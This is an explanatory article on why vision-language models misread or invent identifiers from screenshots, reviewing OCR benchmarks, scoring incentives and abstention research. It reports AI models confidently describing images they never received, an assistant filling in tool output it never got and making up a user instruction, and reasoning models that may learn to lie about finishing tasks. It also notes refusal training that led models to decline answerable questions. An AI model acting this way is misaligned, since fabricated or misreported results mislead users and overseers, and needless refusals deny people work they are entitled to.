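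The model's earlier guesses may matter too, because they become part of the context $x$. An ideal reader would ignore them in a random identifier, but a language model might not. One sample UUID that begins `550e8400` appears in a lot of software documentation, and if a model's first few guesses happen to match it, the rest of the sample becomes more likely. This is also an inference, but there is good evidence that a VLM's own output can outweigh the image. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* reports that DeepSeek-OCR, given a story of about 3,500 tokens as images, got stuck repeating "The first time in the past". *Reading or Guessing?* also found such loops in VLM transcriptions of old books, but none in the output of two traditional OCR programs on the same pages.

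### Amazon's tests with altered words

Researchers at Amazon tested what happens when the text in an image is clear but improbable. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* they took 1,706 documents from two sources, arXiv papers and GitHub pages, and made three altered versions of each. They changed only words of four letters or more, leaving out very common words:

- Random: every letter becomes a random one, so "standard" might become "xkpmewqi".
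- Scramble: the inner letters change places, giving "sdanartd".
- Visual: look-alikes replace some letters, giving "stsnbard".

They then turned the altered text into page images and asked each system to transcribe them without adding anything that wasn't in the document. The altered text counted as the correct answer. The table gives the change in F1 on the arXiv documents, compared with the unaltered pages. F1 is a word-level score that falls when a system misses words on the page or outputs words that aren't there.

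| System | Random | Scramble | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B (general VLM) | −9.9 | −11.4 | −14.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (general VLM) | −1.9 | −6.5 | −12.4 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 (VLM for OCR) | −4.7 | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| GLM-OCR (VLM for OCR) | +0.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Tesseract (pipeline OCR) | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

Tesseract did about as well on nonsense as on English, although it scored lower than the larger Qwen model on clean pages (89.0 against 92.6).

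The random words are the closest thing in the study to identifiers. The drops look small because F1 covers the whole page, and the researchers altered only about 12% of the words in the arXiv set (167 of 1,361 on average). If all the extra errors fell on those words, Qwen3-VL-235B's drop of 1.9 points would mean that it got roughly one random word in six wrong, and Qwen3-VL-4B's drop of 9.9 points would mean about four in five.

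This rough calculation is not from the paper, and it probably overstates the errors, since Qwen3-VL-4B lost 14.2 points in the visual column, more than it could have lost by getting every altered word wrong and nothing else. Part of that loss must come from unaltered words or from the way the score counts words. On the GitHub documents, where about 8% of the words were altered, the same calculation again gives about one in six for the larger model but only a little over half for the smaller one, so the estimate is more consistent for the larger model.

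Amazon's researchers also checked what the models wrote when they got an altered word wrong. With look-alike letters, 64% of the smaller Qwen model's errors and 80% of the larger one's were the original English word, as the "scrver" calculation would predict. With random letters, under 1% of errors were the original word, which makes sense because a reader can't get from "xkpmewqi" back to "standard". The paper describes both kinds of error as rewriting towards something more plausible, but it doesn't show this for random strings. A model that returns "xkpmevqi" for "xkpmewqi" may just have misread a letter.

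The effect of model size also depended on the type of alteration. The larger Qwen model was far better than the smaller one at reading random strings but nearly as bad with look-alikes. It seems to be better at reading individual characters, which is encouraging for identifiers, but it is still quick to correct near-words.

### A larger test, and an exception

A longer paper by the same group, also titled *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, introduces FaithC4, a benchmark of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, set in 9-point type with about 5% of the characters altered. The paper tests 15 systems, including some commercial ones. When random letters replaced 4.1% of the English words, the error rate, again over all words on the page, rose by 3.21 points for InternVL3.5-4B, 0.59 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.20 for Tesseract. By the same rough arithmetic, GPT-5.4-mini got at most about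 one random word in seven wrong. The error rate didn't rise for Gemini-3-Flash, but that result covers only the 456 of 500 English documents that the model processed successfully in every version, so it leaves out some failures.

The differences were even larger for scrambled words. OlmOCR-2-7B, a VLM built for OCR, turned 59% of them back into the original word and Qwen3.5-4B did so for 27%, while Gemini-3-Flash and the traditional programs restored none. The researchers conclude that models with a stronger language prior rewrite more. Gemini-3-Flash is hard to fit into that account, since it is a general-purpose model and there is no reason to think its command of English is weaker than a four-billion-parameter model's. A simpler explanation, based on the product formula, is that a model with strong expectations can still copy faithfully if it gets enough evidence from the picture to outweigh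 them.

FaithC4 also shows that scrambling some words on a page can increase errors on the untouched words. For Qwen3-VL-4B, these errors became up to 7.3 times as common as on clean pages. Earlier mistakes feeding into later ones may explain part of this increase, but they can't explain all of it, because the rate also rose by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.7 for traditional OCR programs, which don't predict each token from their own previous text.

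The researchers then examined the inner workings of Qwen3-VL-4B and found that it rewrote a word only when its internal representation of the altered word stayed close to that of the original. It rewrote up to 10% of words with four to six letters, but none with more than seven. A legible UUID is long and doesn't resemble any word, so this evidence suggests that a model should seldom "correct" it as it would a typo. A seven-character commit hash might be more at risk, particularly if it contains a word like `cafe`.

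### MMOTEL and PULLa

In the NeurIPS paper *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test, TextTrap, on photographs. They edited a "MOTEL" sign to show "MMOTEL" and a "PULL" sign to show "PULLa", and the models still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL".

TextHalu-Bench is a broader test, with 1,730 samples from public collections of street signs, number plates, industrial labels and similar pictures, chosen for text with little or no meaning, such as isolated numbers and incomplete words. Some questions ask the model to write out the text, and others ask it to choose among answers that include look-alikes. People got an F1 score of 96.8, compared with 45.3 for GPT-4o and 48.3 for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Both models are old now. Many of the pictures also have poor contrast or something covering part of the text, so the scores don't separate errors on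 unreadable characters from errors where the model overrode readable ones.

A language model passes its data through a stack of layers and normally produces an answer only from the last. Liu and colleagues ran the data from each layer through the output step early and compared the probability of the wrong token with that of the right one. They also measured how much of each layer's attention went to the part of the picture containing the text. Layers with more attention on the text tended to favour the wrong token less, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 on three benchmarks.

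A correlation between layers doesn't prove that attention to the text prevents errors, although Liu and colleagues lean toward that view. Their next experiment is better evidence. They found the layer with the most attention on the text and mixed its data into the last layer's at a ratio of one to nine. Without retraining, Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 48.3 to 53.8, and the score of a smaller model, Mini-Monkey, rose from 46.5 to 50.6. So in some cases information about the right characters had got past the encoder and reached the middle of the language model, but the final layers didn't use it well. The gain closed only about a ninth of Qwen2.5-VL's gap to human performance. In a separate comparison, showing Mini-Monkey its own answer and asking it to look again added only 0.3 points.

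### When the characters are gone

Amazon's pages and the "MMOTEL" sign show legible text that the model overrides because it is improbable. An unreadable screenshot has little or nothing to override. *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to this. It introduces DocHallu, a set of 2,671 pairs of document images, with one intact and one damaged image in each pair. The paper uses "perceptual hallucination" to mean that a model states information as if it had seen it, although the visual evidence is missing or damaged. Every model tested did this, and more often with numbers than with text.

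The product formula predicts a difference of that kind, since damaged words are easier to restore from context than damaged numbers. But the benchmark may understate the problem for UUIDs, because the numbers in a business document include dates and totals, which are easier to guess than a random identifier.

Hwang and colleagues also used activation patching to find where the errors arise. The technique works as follows:

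1. Run the model on the intact image and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the damaged image, where it gives a wrong answer.
3. Run it on the damaged image again, but replace the values of one component with the saved ones.

If the answer becomes correct, that component carried information that the damage had removed. Repeating the third step for many components shows where the damage matters. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to another error, describing objects missing from the picture, in five VLMs. On DocHallu, the results suggested that errors enter in the vision encoder, after which the language model can amplify them.

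The patching result doesn't quite show that the encoder is at fault, because it fits both an encoder that discards legible detail and a damaged image with no detail left. Replacing the encoder's whole output with the values from the intact image gives the language model exactly the input it received for that image, so it has to give the same answer. This would happen even with a perfect encoder. The amplification finding is more informative, since it suggests that the language model turns a weak or faulty signal into a definite wrong answer instead of passing on the uncertainty.

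### Lost in the encoder, or overruled by language?

When a model misreads a character that was readable in the screenshot, the encoder may not have passed on enough detail to identify it, or the language prior may have outweighed the detail it did pass on. A larger crop helps with lost detail, but a strong enough prior could still cause the model to get a sharp character wrong.

A test in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* shows that a VLM can misread text that is legible in the image. On pages of random letters, PaddleOCR-v5, a pipeline OCR program, got 89.5% right, down from 94.4% on ordinary text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large VLM, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%. The letters were evidently readable, so the VLM's additional errors arose somewhere in its processing, but the comparison doesn't show where.

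Results from DeepSeek-OCR are good evidence that the encoder contributes to these errors. The system has several modes that represent the same page with different numbers of visual tokens, while the language model stays the same.

| Mode | Ordinary text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny (fewest visual tokens) | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| Small | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| Base (most of the three) | 97.9% | 61.7% |

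More visual tokens raised accuracy by about 10 points on ordinary text and 42 on random letters. Since the language model didn't change, the gain must have come from better visual evidence. The paper's conclusion that most of the model's accuracy in compressed modes is "linguistic hallucination" is too strong, because part of the drop may come from unfamiliarity. But the table shows that the prior hides much of the difference between modes. Someone testing only on prose would think the Tiny mode was nearly as good as Base.

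The paper also gives an example of the balance shifting as the evidence weakens. In a story rendered as images, a bookstore stands on Xingfu Road. With about 2,500 tokens of text, DeepSeek-OCR read the name as "Yingxiu Road", which is wrong but still resembles a Chinese name. With about 3,000 tokens, it read "Kingfisher Road".

Resolution has a similar effect in *Glyph*. Cheng and colleagues raised the resolution of the rendered text from 72 to 120 dots per inch without retraining the model, and its average score on the Ruler benchmark, excluding the UUID task, rose from 72% to 95%. *MonkeyOCRv2* instead trained the encoder to reconstruct images before it learned to read, which improved the model's score on CHAOS-Bench by only 2.6%. This test, from *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), alters one character in two or three words on each page and checks whether the model keeps the resulting nonsense words.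 *HunyuanOCR-1.5* reports that even the better models keep few of them.

Other results point to the language side. In TextHalu-Bench, adjusting the layers of the language model recovered characters that the encoder must already have passed on. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, by Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, studied counting instead of reading. Models were asked to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. When there were few objects, the models often corrected the number, but as the count rose they increasingly accepted the number in the question. The researchers traced this tendency to a small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which tokens it draws on. The formula predicts this behaviour, since a picture gives weaker evidence between nine and ten objects than between three and four. The result also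 suggests, though nobody tested this on identifiers, that users should avoid putting a guess in the question ("is that 7f3a?") when the characters are hard to read.

Further training can also make a model rely less on the text it expects. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) added a training stage that rewards faithful copying. With this stage, Qwen3.5-2B kept 8.5 percentage points more of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench than with a standard reinforcement learning method. The training may also change the encoder, so the gain doesn't clearly support either explanation. Before the extra training, Qwen3.5-2B kept only 4% of the altered words on CHAOS-Bench's academic pages, but it identified 76% of the planted errors in another test that shows familiar passages on a plain background. The two tests use different text and scores, so the comparison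 is only weak evidence that the same model may copy or correct errors depending on how clearly it sees them.

*Reading or Guessing?* tried to separate the explanations by comparing the probability of each token in the answer with its probability when the model gets no image. Language alone can explain a wrong word that remains likely without the image, but if the word's probability depends on the image, the model was responding to something in the picture. On Ancient Greek, olmOCR-2-7B fitted the language explanation, because the image had less influence when it replaced one real word with another than when it made ordinary misreadings. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, and for Qwen3-VL-2B the difference wasn't significant. Similar-looking errors can therefore have different causes in different models.

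The same paper tested two methods meant to weaken the language prior while the model is writing. Both compare the model's normal predictions with those it makes from a degraded or missing image, and favour predictions that the real image makes more likely. One method, M3ID, reduced the Qwen models' errors in Greek but increased them in Arabic. The other, VCD, helped in Arabic but made no significant difference in Greek. If the language prior were the only problem, weakening it should have helped more consistently.

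The encoder explanation seems stronger for invented identifiers. A language prior can turn "scrver" into "server" because "server" is a known word, but it has almost no preference among the digits of a random UUID, so it can't easily overrule a digit that came through clearly. When downscaling, blur or the encoder itself removes too much detail, the prior determines what the model's replacement looks like. The explanation is more mixed for misread identifiers, because a slight preference for `cafe` or a familiar prefix might decide how the model reads an unclear character.

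This is still an inference from similar cases, because none of these studies used screenshots of identifiers. Researchers could test it directly with a fairly simple experiment, in which they show a model thousands of random UUIDs at different sizes and train a small separate program to recover each digit from the encoder's output alone. Where the program found the right digit but the model wrote a different one, the fault would lie in the language model. If the program also failed, the detail was probably lost before it reached the language model.

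## Why the model answers instead of saying it cannot read

An assistant that returns an invented UUID has failed both to read the digits and to report that it couldn't. These failures need different remedies. When each character is only 3 pixels wide, even the best model may be unable to read the UUID without a larger crop from the user. But a model that can write English can say "I can't make out the last group" however bad the image is.

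Failing to report that part of an ID is illegible usually does more harm than failing to read it. A user who learns that the last group of a UUID is illegible can take another screenshot in a minute, but one who gets a complete, invented UUID may spend an hour searching the logs for a request that never happened.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a well-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and it will make errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because no pattern in the data separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, ought to teach it to admit when it doesn't know. They argue that it fails to do so because most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for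 admitting ignorance.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes an example that resembles a request for an identifier. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all wrong. Like an order number, a birthday in that format has a fixed form, but nobody can work out its contents from context.

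Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. A model that has narrowed one smudged digit to 8 or b gains half a point on average by picking one. With four completely unreadable hexadecimal digits, the average gain is only 1/65,536 of a point, but still above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

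Kalai and colleagues also checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Under that grading, a model that always guesses will rank above one that knows the same things but admits uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that even there an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with some invented details.

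### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold $t$ and tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns zero, but a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

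$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs one point, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs nine. (For $t = 0.75$ the paper gives a penalty of 2, which must be a slip, since the formula gives 3.)

At 99% accuracy per character, a model has a 72.5% chance of getting a whole UUID right. At $t = 0.9$, its expected score for answering is $0.725 - 0.275 \times 9 \approx -1.75$, so it should abstain. It should still answer when asked for a seven-character commit hash, which it has a 93.2% chance of getting right.

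| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score, UUID | Expected score, short hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.75 | 0.32 |

To make answering worthwhile for the UUID at $t = 0.9$, the model would need about 99.7% accuracy per character.

The right threshold depends on how the identifier will be used. If a wrong value does the user $L$ times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even point is $t = L/(1+L)$. A wrong request ID that fails at the first lookup might waste about as much time as a right one saves, which makes $t$ 0.5. If someone is about to delete a record, a wrong ID could easily do 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, which makes $t$ 0.99. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm, but they consider this impractical for a general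 test because the harm varies by user and application. They think a somewhat arbitrary threshold is good enough if the instructions state it.

The rule applies to each picture separately. The model in the earlier example can't read one screenshot in 100 but reads the rest perfectly. At $t = 0.9$, it averages $0.99 - 0.01 \times 9 = 0.90$ points if it always answers and 0.99 if it abstains on the unreadable screenshot. Under right-or-wrong grading, both policies score 0.99 (apart from the negligible chance of a lucky guess), so the scores don't distinguish an assistant that invents identifiers from one that never does.

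### How far the argument goes

The paper shows what a score-maximising test-taker would do, but it doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk (Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

Figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) illustrate the incentive. The models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The last column applies the penalty for $t = 0.9$ to these figures, although the models were not told about any penalty.

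| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Score at $t = 0$ | Score at $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −6.51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −2.12 |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the newer model, but it was also wrong about three times as often. The newer model apparently declined to answer about half the questions. The comparison supports the claim that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing. It also shows that developers don't have to follow that incentive, because OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy.

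Right-or-wrong grading gives a model no practical reason to invent a version 4 UUID when it can't read any of it. The chance of guessing all 122 random bits is so small that no training run would ever reward a correct guess, so inventing and abstaining would both score zero every time. The grading could still encourage invention indirectly. A model might learn to guess on questions where guesses are often right, such as multiple choice or a digit that could be 8 or b, and carry the habit over to UUIDs, where the scoring wouldn't discourage it.

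The incentive to guess is more direct if the score counts matching characters, as OCR scores usually do. Even a wholly invented UUID then scores higher than a blank, because about three digits and all four hyphens will match. *Teaching LLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR* similarly argues that post-training for accuracy encourages models to guess when they are unsure of the text in a damaged document.

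The penalty rule also works only if the model has a usable estimate of $p$. A model that is 99% confident in an invented UUID will answer at any of the thresholds in the table. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing for this by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across several thresholds, without asking it to state a probability. Models may have internal signs of uncertainty that never appear in their answers, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for such signs. Better scoring could teach a model to act on these signs if they are reliable, but otherwise penalties will mostly make it decline to answer at the wrong times.

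Kalai and colleagues argue that when a model has a search tool, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. The same applies to a tool for zooming in on an image when the enlarged image is still too blurry to read.

### Questions about pictures that aren't there

Researchers can study a model's failure to say that it cannot read an identifier separately from its failure to read it by removing the image. Differences in how well models read images then can't affect the result.

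In August 2025, OpenAI tested models on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, with the images removed. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The system card gives the same results and identifies the GPT-5 model as gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers.

Such a large drop shows that language models can avoid this behaviour, but OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on much the same situation. It gave the model tasks with something essential missing, such as a question about an unavailable image, and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement was far smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline because they are unanswerable or lack information. The share that the model declined rose from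 44% to 53%. A model can therefore learn to report a missing image without becoming equally good at reporting other gaps, and an illegible group of digits in a screenshot differs from both the missing images and the AbstentionBench questions.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested a wider range of models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Johnson's complaint. They asked 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to handwriting, without sending any pictures. On average, the models produced what the researchers call a mirage, a description of the nonexistent image that expresses no doubt, more than 60% of the time.

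When asked "What is the license plate number shown?", Gemini 3 Pro answered that it was BYR 3342 and that the plate was from Texas. The invented number has the three letters and four digits of an ordinary Texas plate. When two versions of Gemini were asked to transcribe the same missing handwritten note, one gave a reminder about the expiry date of some milk and the other gave an apology for not being strong enough.

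The 60% figure may be somewhat too high. Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted every other response as a mirage. That would include a vague reply that didn't describe a picture. The figure also isn't comparable with GPT-5's 9% on CharXiv, because the questions and graders differed and the *Mirage* average includes models running with little or no reasoning.

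Later work found similar rates in other models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 vision-language models, on 19,004 samples that included unrelated and blank images.

A missing image should be easier to detect than a blurred digit. If a model invents a number plate when given no image, there is little reason to expect it to flag four smudged characters. A model that flags a missing image still needs a separate test on illegible text, because the window, the labels and most of the digits in a blurred screenshot may look normal.

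In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without their images, first with no comment and then with a note that the image was missing and an instruction to take its best guess. GPT-5.1 usually did worse with the note. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, it did better without the note in 23 of 30 categories and better with it in five. This complicates the comparison with a student who knowingly bluffs, because such a student should do equally well either way.

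Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model behaves as though the picture exists, it works differently and uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess, but they didn't examine the mechanism. The note also included instructions for the model to rely on its knowledge and explain its choice, which could have changed the answers in other ways. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model which invents an ID has detected that it can't read the screen and failed to report it.

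### What training leaves out

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Training sets normally pair each question with the picture it is about, so training doesn't determine what the model should do when the picture is blank or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues suppose the model then answers as if it had the kind of picture that usually goes with such a question, which for a request to read an ID would be a screenshot with a legible ID.

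They also argue that ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring pictures. If $A$ is the answer, $V$ the picture and $Q$ the question, then the best possible model that ignores the picture has a training loss higher than the best model overall by

$$I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Once the question is known, a picture adds at most one bit of information about the answer to a yes-or-no question, and close to zero if the answer is nearly always yes. For 46% of the questions in one collection covering ten fields, at least one of five commercial models could answer without the picture.

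That part of the explanation doesn't fit identifiers well. A random UUID contains 122 random bits that the model can get only from the picture, so a model that ignored pictures would do very badly on any training example that asked for one. Training on such examples should teach the model to read UUIDs when it can, but not what to do when it can't, so the gap in the training data still matters. Some training sets might even teach the model to produce a complete value however bad the picture is, because the developer made damaged examples by blurring clean pages and kept the full text as the correct answer.

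To test their explanation, Ahmed and colleagues added the missing cases. They showed each training question with its proper picture, a blank one, a wrong picture from the same field and a wrong picture from a different field, and trained the model to decline in all but the first case. Before this training, ten VLMs gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of questions with blank or wrong pictures. Afterwards the range was 3% to 18%. Generic refusal training didn't produce the effect, which suggests that the model has to be trained on blank and wrong pictures.

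Most of the remaining errors came from pictures that were of the right kind but were not the right picture. For a coding assistant, the equivalent would be an old screenshot of the same admin page with a different order open. The training also made models decline some questions they could have answered. The rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point, so it is hard to predict how cautious a model will become.

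The results favour the training-gap explanation for missing and wrong images, but they don't rule out the scoring explanation. The new examples filled a gap in the data, but they were also the first in which the correct answer was to decline. OpenAI's training of gpt-5-thinking also made both changes. Scoring probably matters more for half-legible text, because guesses there are often right.

### Pressure from the request

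The wording of a prompt can make an honest answer less likely. "What is the request ID in this screenshot?" presupposes that the screenshot contains a request ID and that the model can read it. The model has to reject the second presupposition to say that the ID is illegible, but it can give a plausible ID without rejecting either.

An instruction to rely on the picture can make this worse. Asadi and colleagues repeated their test, still without images, using a prompt that told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence. This instruction also implied that a picture existed. The mirage rate rose for nearly all the models, in most cases to between 90% and 100%.

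Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" sharply raised the rates at which models answered as if they had an image in the API. Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than in the API, but adding that line removed most of the difference. This matters for coding tools because if a tool writes a label for an attached image into the conversation but the upload fails, the label falsely indicates that the model has a picture.

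Asking whether the ID is legible before asking for it helps, because the first question doesn't assume that the model can read it. But permission to abstain isn't always enough. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates in response to the birthday prompt, which included an instruction to answer only if it knew. The prompt specified a format for the date but not for "I don't know", which may have contributed to the wrong answers.

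Strict output formats create a similar problem. When OpenAI repeated its missing-image test in December 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking at first seemed to invent answers more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes this partly to prompts with strict requirements such as "Only output an integer". A model can't both follow that instruction and explain that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the instruction.

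Developers often impose such formats without thinking of them as pressure. Suppose a program extracts request IDs from screenshots and expects the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Its schema, the description of what the answer may contain, might define the ID as follows:

```json
"request_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^req_[0-9a-f]{16}$" }
```

If the schema requires the ID field, every valid answer contains `req_` and sixteen hexadecimal digits. Some APIs enforce the schema by blocking every token that would break it, so the model will produce sixteen digits even if it would otherwise have written "illegible". Better training can't help because the API blocks the honest answer.

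Changing the type to `["string", "null"]` lets the model abstain by returning `null`, the usual JSON value for missing data, though a model that strongly tends to guess may still fill in the digits. A required text field without a pattern lets the model write "illegible", but a program that expects an ID may reject that answer or, worse, store it as an ID.

### Invented details in text-only work

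Models also invent identifiers when the task involves no picture. In the April 2026 Hacker News comment about a fabricated git SHA suffix, Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team suspected a feature called adaptive thinking, which lets the model set how much it reasons before answering on each turn. The user's sessions were set to high effort throughout, but the turns with fabrications contained no reasoning.

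Reasoning before answering might help, because the model can first detect that the commit hash isn't in its context and run `git log`. A model that starts the answer immediately may write the word "commit" without having the hash, and the most probable continuation is a string of hexadecimal digits.

However, the comment reports a correlation in five transcripts, and adaptive thinking doesn't skip reasoning at random. The model may have skipped it on turns that looked like routine copying, where a missing detail may also be easiest to overlook. In that case, the task would explain both the lack of reasoning and the error.

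As a workaround, Cherny suggested a setting that turns off adaptive thinking and gives the model a fixed reasoning budget. JamesSwift, a user in the same thread, tried it and soon reported similarly poor results. He wrote that in one later session Claude Code hallucinated an answer without researching anything, and he concluded that disabling adaptive thinking wasn't the solution. Another user, allisdust, said the setting made a huge difference. Neither described a controlled comparison, and JamesSwift didn't say whether any of his new failures involved an identifier.

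The missing-image tests also suggest that reasoning doesn't always make a model honest. OpenAI's o3 reasons before it answers but still usually gave confident answers about the absent charts. OpenAI explains in *Introducing GPT-5* that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident, or to lie about finishing a task, if that earns a high reward in training. Extra reasoning gives a model a chance to notice what is missing, but training affects whether the model reports the problem.

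A tool that returns nothing can leave the same kind of gap as a missing image. yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects user reports of this. Claude Code can run several commands at once, and if one fails, it may cancel the others, whose results then come back empty. According to the reports, Opus 4.8 sometimes filled in the output it expected, and in one case it also made up an instruction from the user. yurukusa sells a handbook on the problem, and the reports are not controlled tests, so they are better treated as leads than as a measure of how often this happens. Screenshots carry a similar risk, because if an assistant opens an image through a tool and the call is cancelled, it may answer a question about an ID in a picture it never received.

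## Telling a reading from an invention

When an ID from a screenshot looks doubtful, the fault may be in the upload, the picture, the model or the software that handled the answer, and each fault leaves a different sign.

| Fault | Sign | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| The image never arrived | The answer would fit any screen of that kind | Ask for an unguessable detail in large type elsewhere in the picture |
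| The image arrived too small | Headings are right, but small text is wrong | Send an enlarged crop and see whether the value changes |
| The model confused look-alike characters | All but one or a few characters match the picture | Zoom in on every 0/O, 1/l and 8/B |
| The model invented the whole value | The format is right, but hardly any other characters match | Compare four clear characters with the picture |
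| The assistant substituted test data | The value exists, but not in the screenshot | Search the project's files and the conversation for it |
| Software altered the number after the model read it | A long number starts correctly but ends in one or more zeros | Compare it with the raw text of the model's answer |

Asking "can you see the image?" is a poor test of whether it arrived, because models often describe pictures they never received. In *Issue with Agent Not Reading Attached Images*, a thread on Cursor's forum from early 2025, several users reported that the assistant couldn't read attachments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of them found that images worked after switching to a GPT model, so trying another model is a quick test. Another suspected that Cursor was putting the wrong image path in the prompt, but when a third user saved the picture in the project, the model found the file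 and still couldn't read it.

Comparing four characters is enough to rule out a wholly invented UUID, since four random hexadecimal digits match by chance only once in 65,536 tries. The digits should come from different groups, including the last, because a model may read the beginning of an identifier and invent the rest. This check will usually miss a single misread digit.

When a model substitutes test data for the ID in a screenshot, as in Johnson's complaint, the error is harder to notice because the value is real. If the reported ID turns up in a search of test files or earlier messages but isn't in the screenshot, the model probably copied it from one of them.

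### Look-alike characters

Hexadecimal doesn't use the letters O, l, S or Z, so a character that could be 0 or O must be 0, and one that could be 1 or l must be 1. Pairs such as 8/B, 6/b and c/e remain ambiguous because hexadecimal uses both characters.

Identifiers that mix digits with upper-case and lower-case letters are much harder to read. They can contain lookalikes such as 0, O and o, or 1, l and I. Letters such as c, s, v, w, x and z also have nearly the same shape in both cases and can be told apart only by height, so a crop should include some neighbouring text for comparison.

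Some schemes leave out the most easily confused characters. Base58, which Bitcoin addresses use, has no 0, O, I or l, and Crockford's Base32 has no I, L, O or U. If a model returns an excluded character, it has certainly made a mistake there, and this may be the only misreading a user can detect from the string alone.

Many programming typefaces put a slash or a dot inside the zero to distinguish it from O. When software shrinks the screenshot, that mark can make the zero look like an 8. A timestamp in the same typeface helps. If the year is known to be 2026, for example, the timestamp shows what a 0, a 2 and a 6 look like at that size. If three characters are still uncertain and each has two candidates, there are eight possible identifiers, few enough to look up one by one.

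### Numbers that change after the model has read them

JavaScript stores ordinary numbers in a format with room for 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{53}$, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, but only every second one from there to $2^{54}$, every fourth one up to $2^{55}$, and so on. JavaScript rounds whole numbers that fall in the gaps. MDN's *Number.MAX_SAFE_INTEGER*, in a standard reference for web developers, gives the safe limit as $2^{53}-1$ and notes that JavaScript treats that limit plus 1 and that limit plus 2 as equal.

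Bhayani (2025), in *JavaScript runtime has an off-by-one bug*, describes this happening in Claude Code. The command `echo 348555896224571969` should repeat the number, but it gave 348555896224571970.

The arithmetic supports the report. The number lies between $2^{58}$ and $2^{59}$, where the numbers that JavaScript can store are 64 apart, and the nearest one ends in 571968. JavaScript prints only as many digits as it needs to identify the stored number and fills the remaining places with zeros, which gives 571970. "Off by one" understates the problem, because all 63 whole numbers ending in 571937 through 571999 come out as the same number, so 63 different orders could appear to share one ID.

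This case involved no image, and it isn't evidence that Claude invented anything. Bhayani blames the display, in which case the model may have had the right number while the user saw the wrong one.

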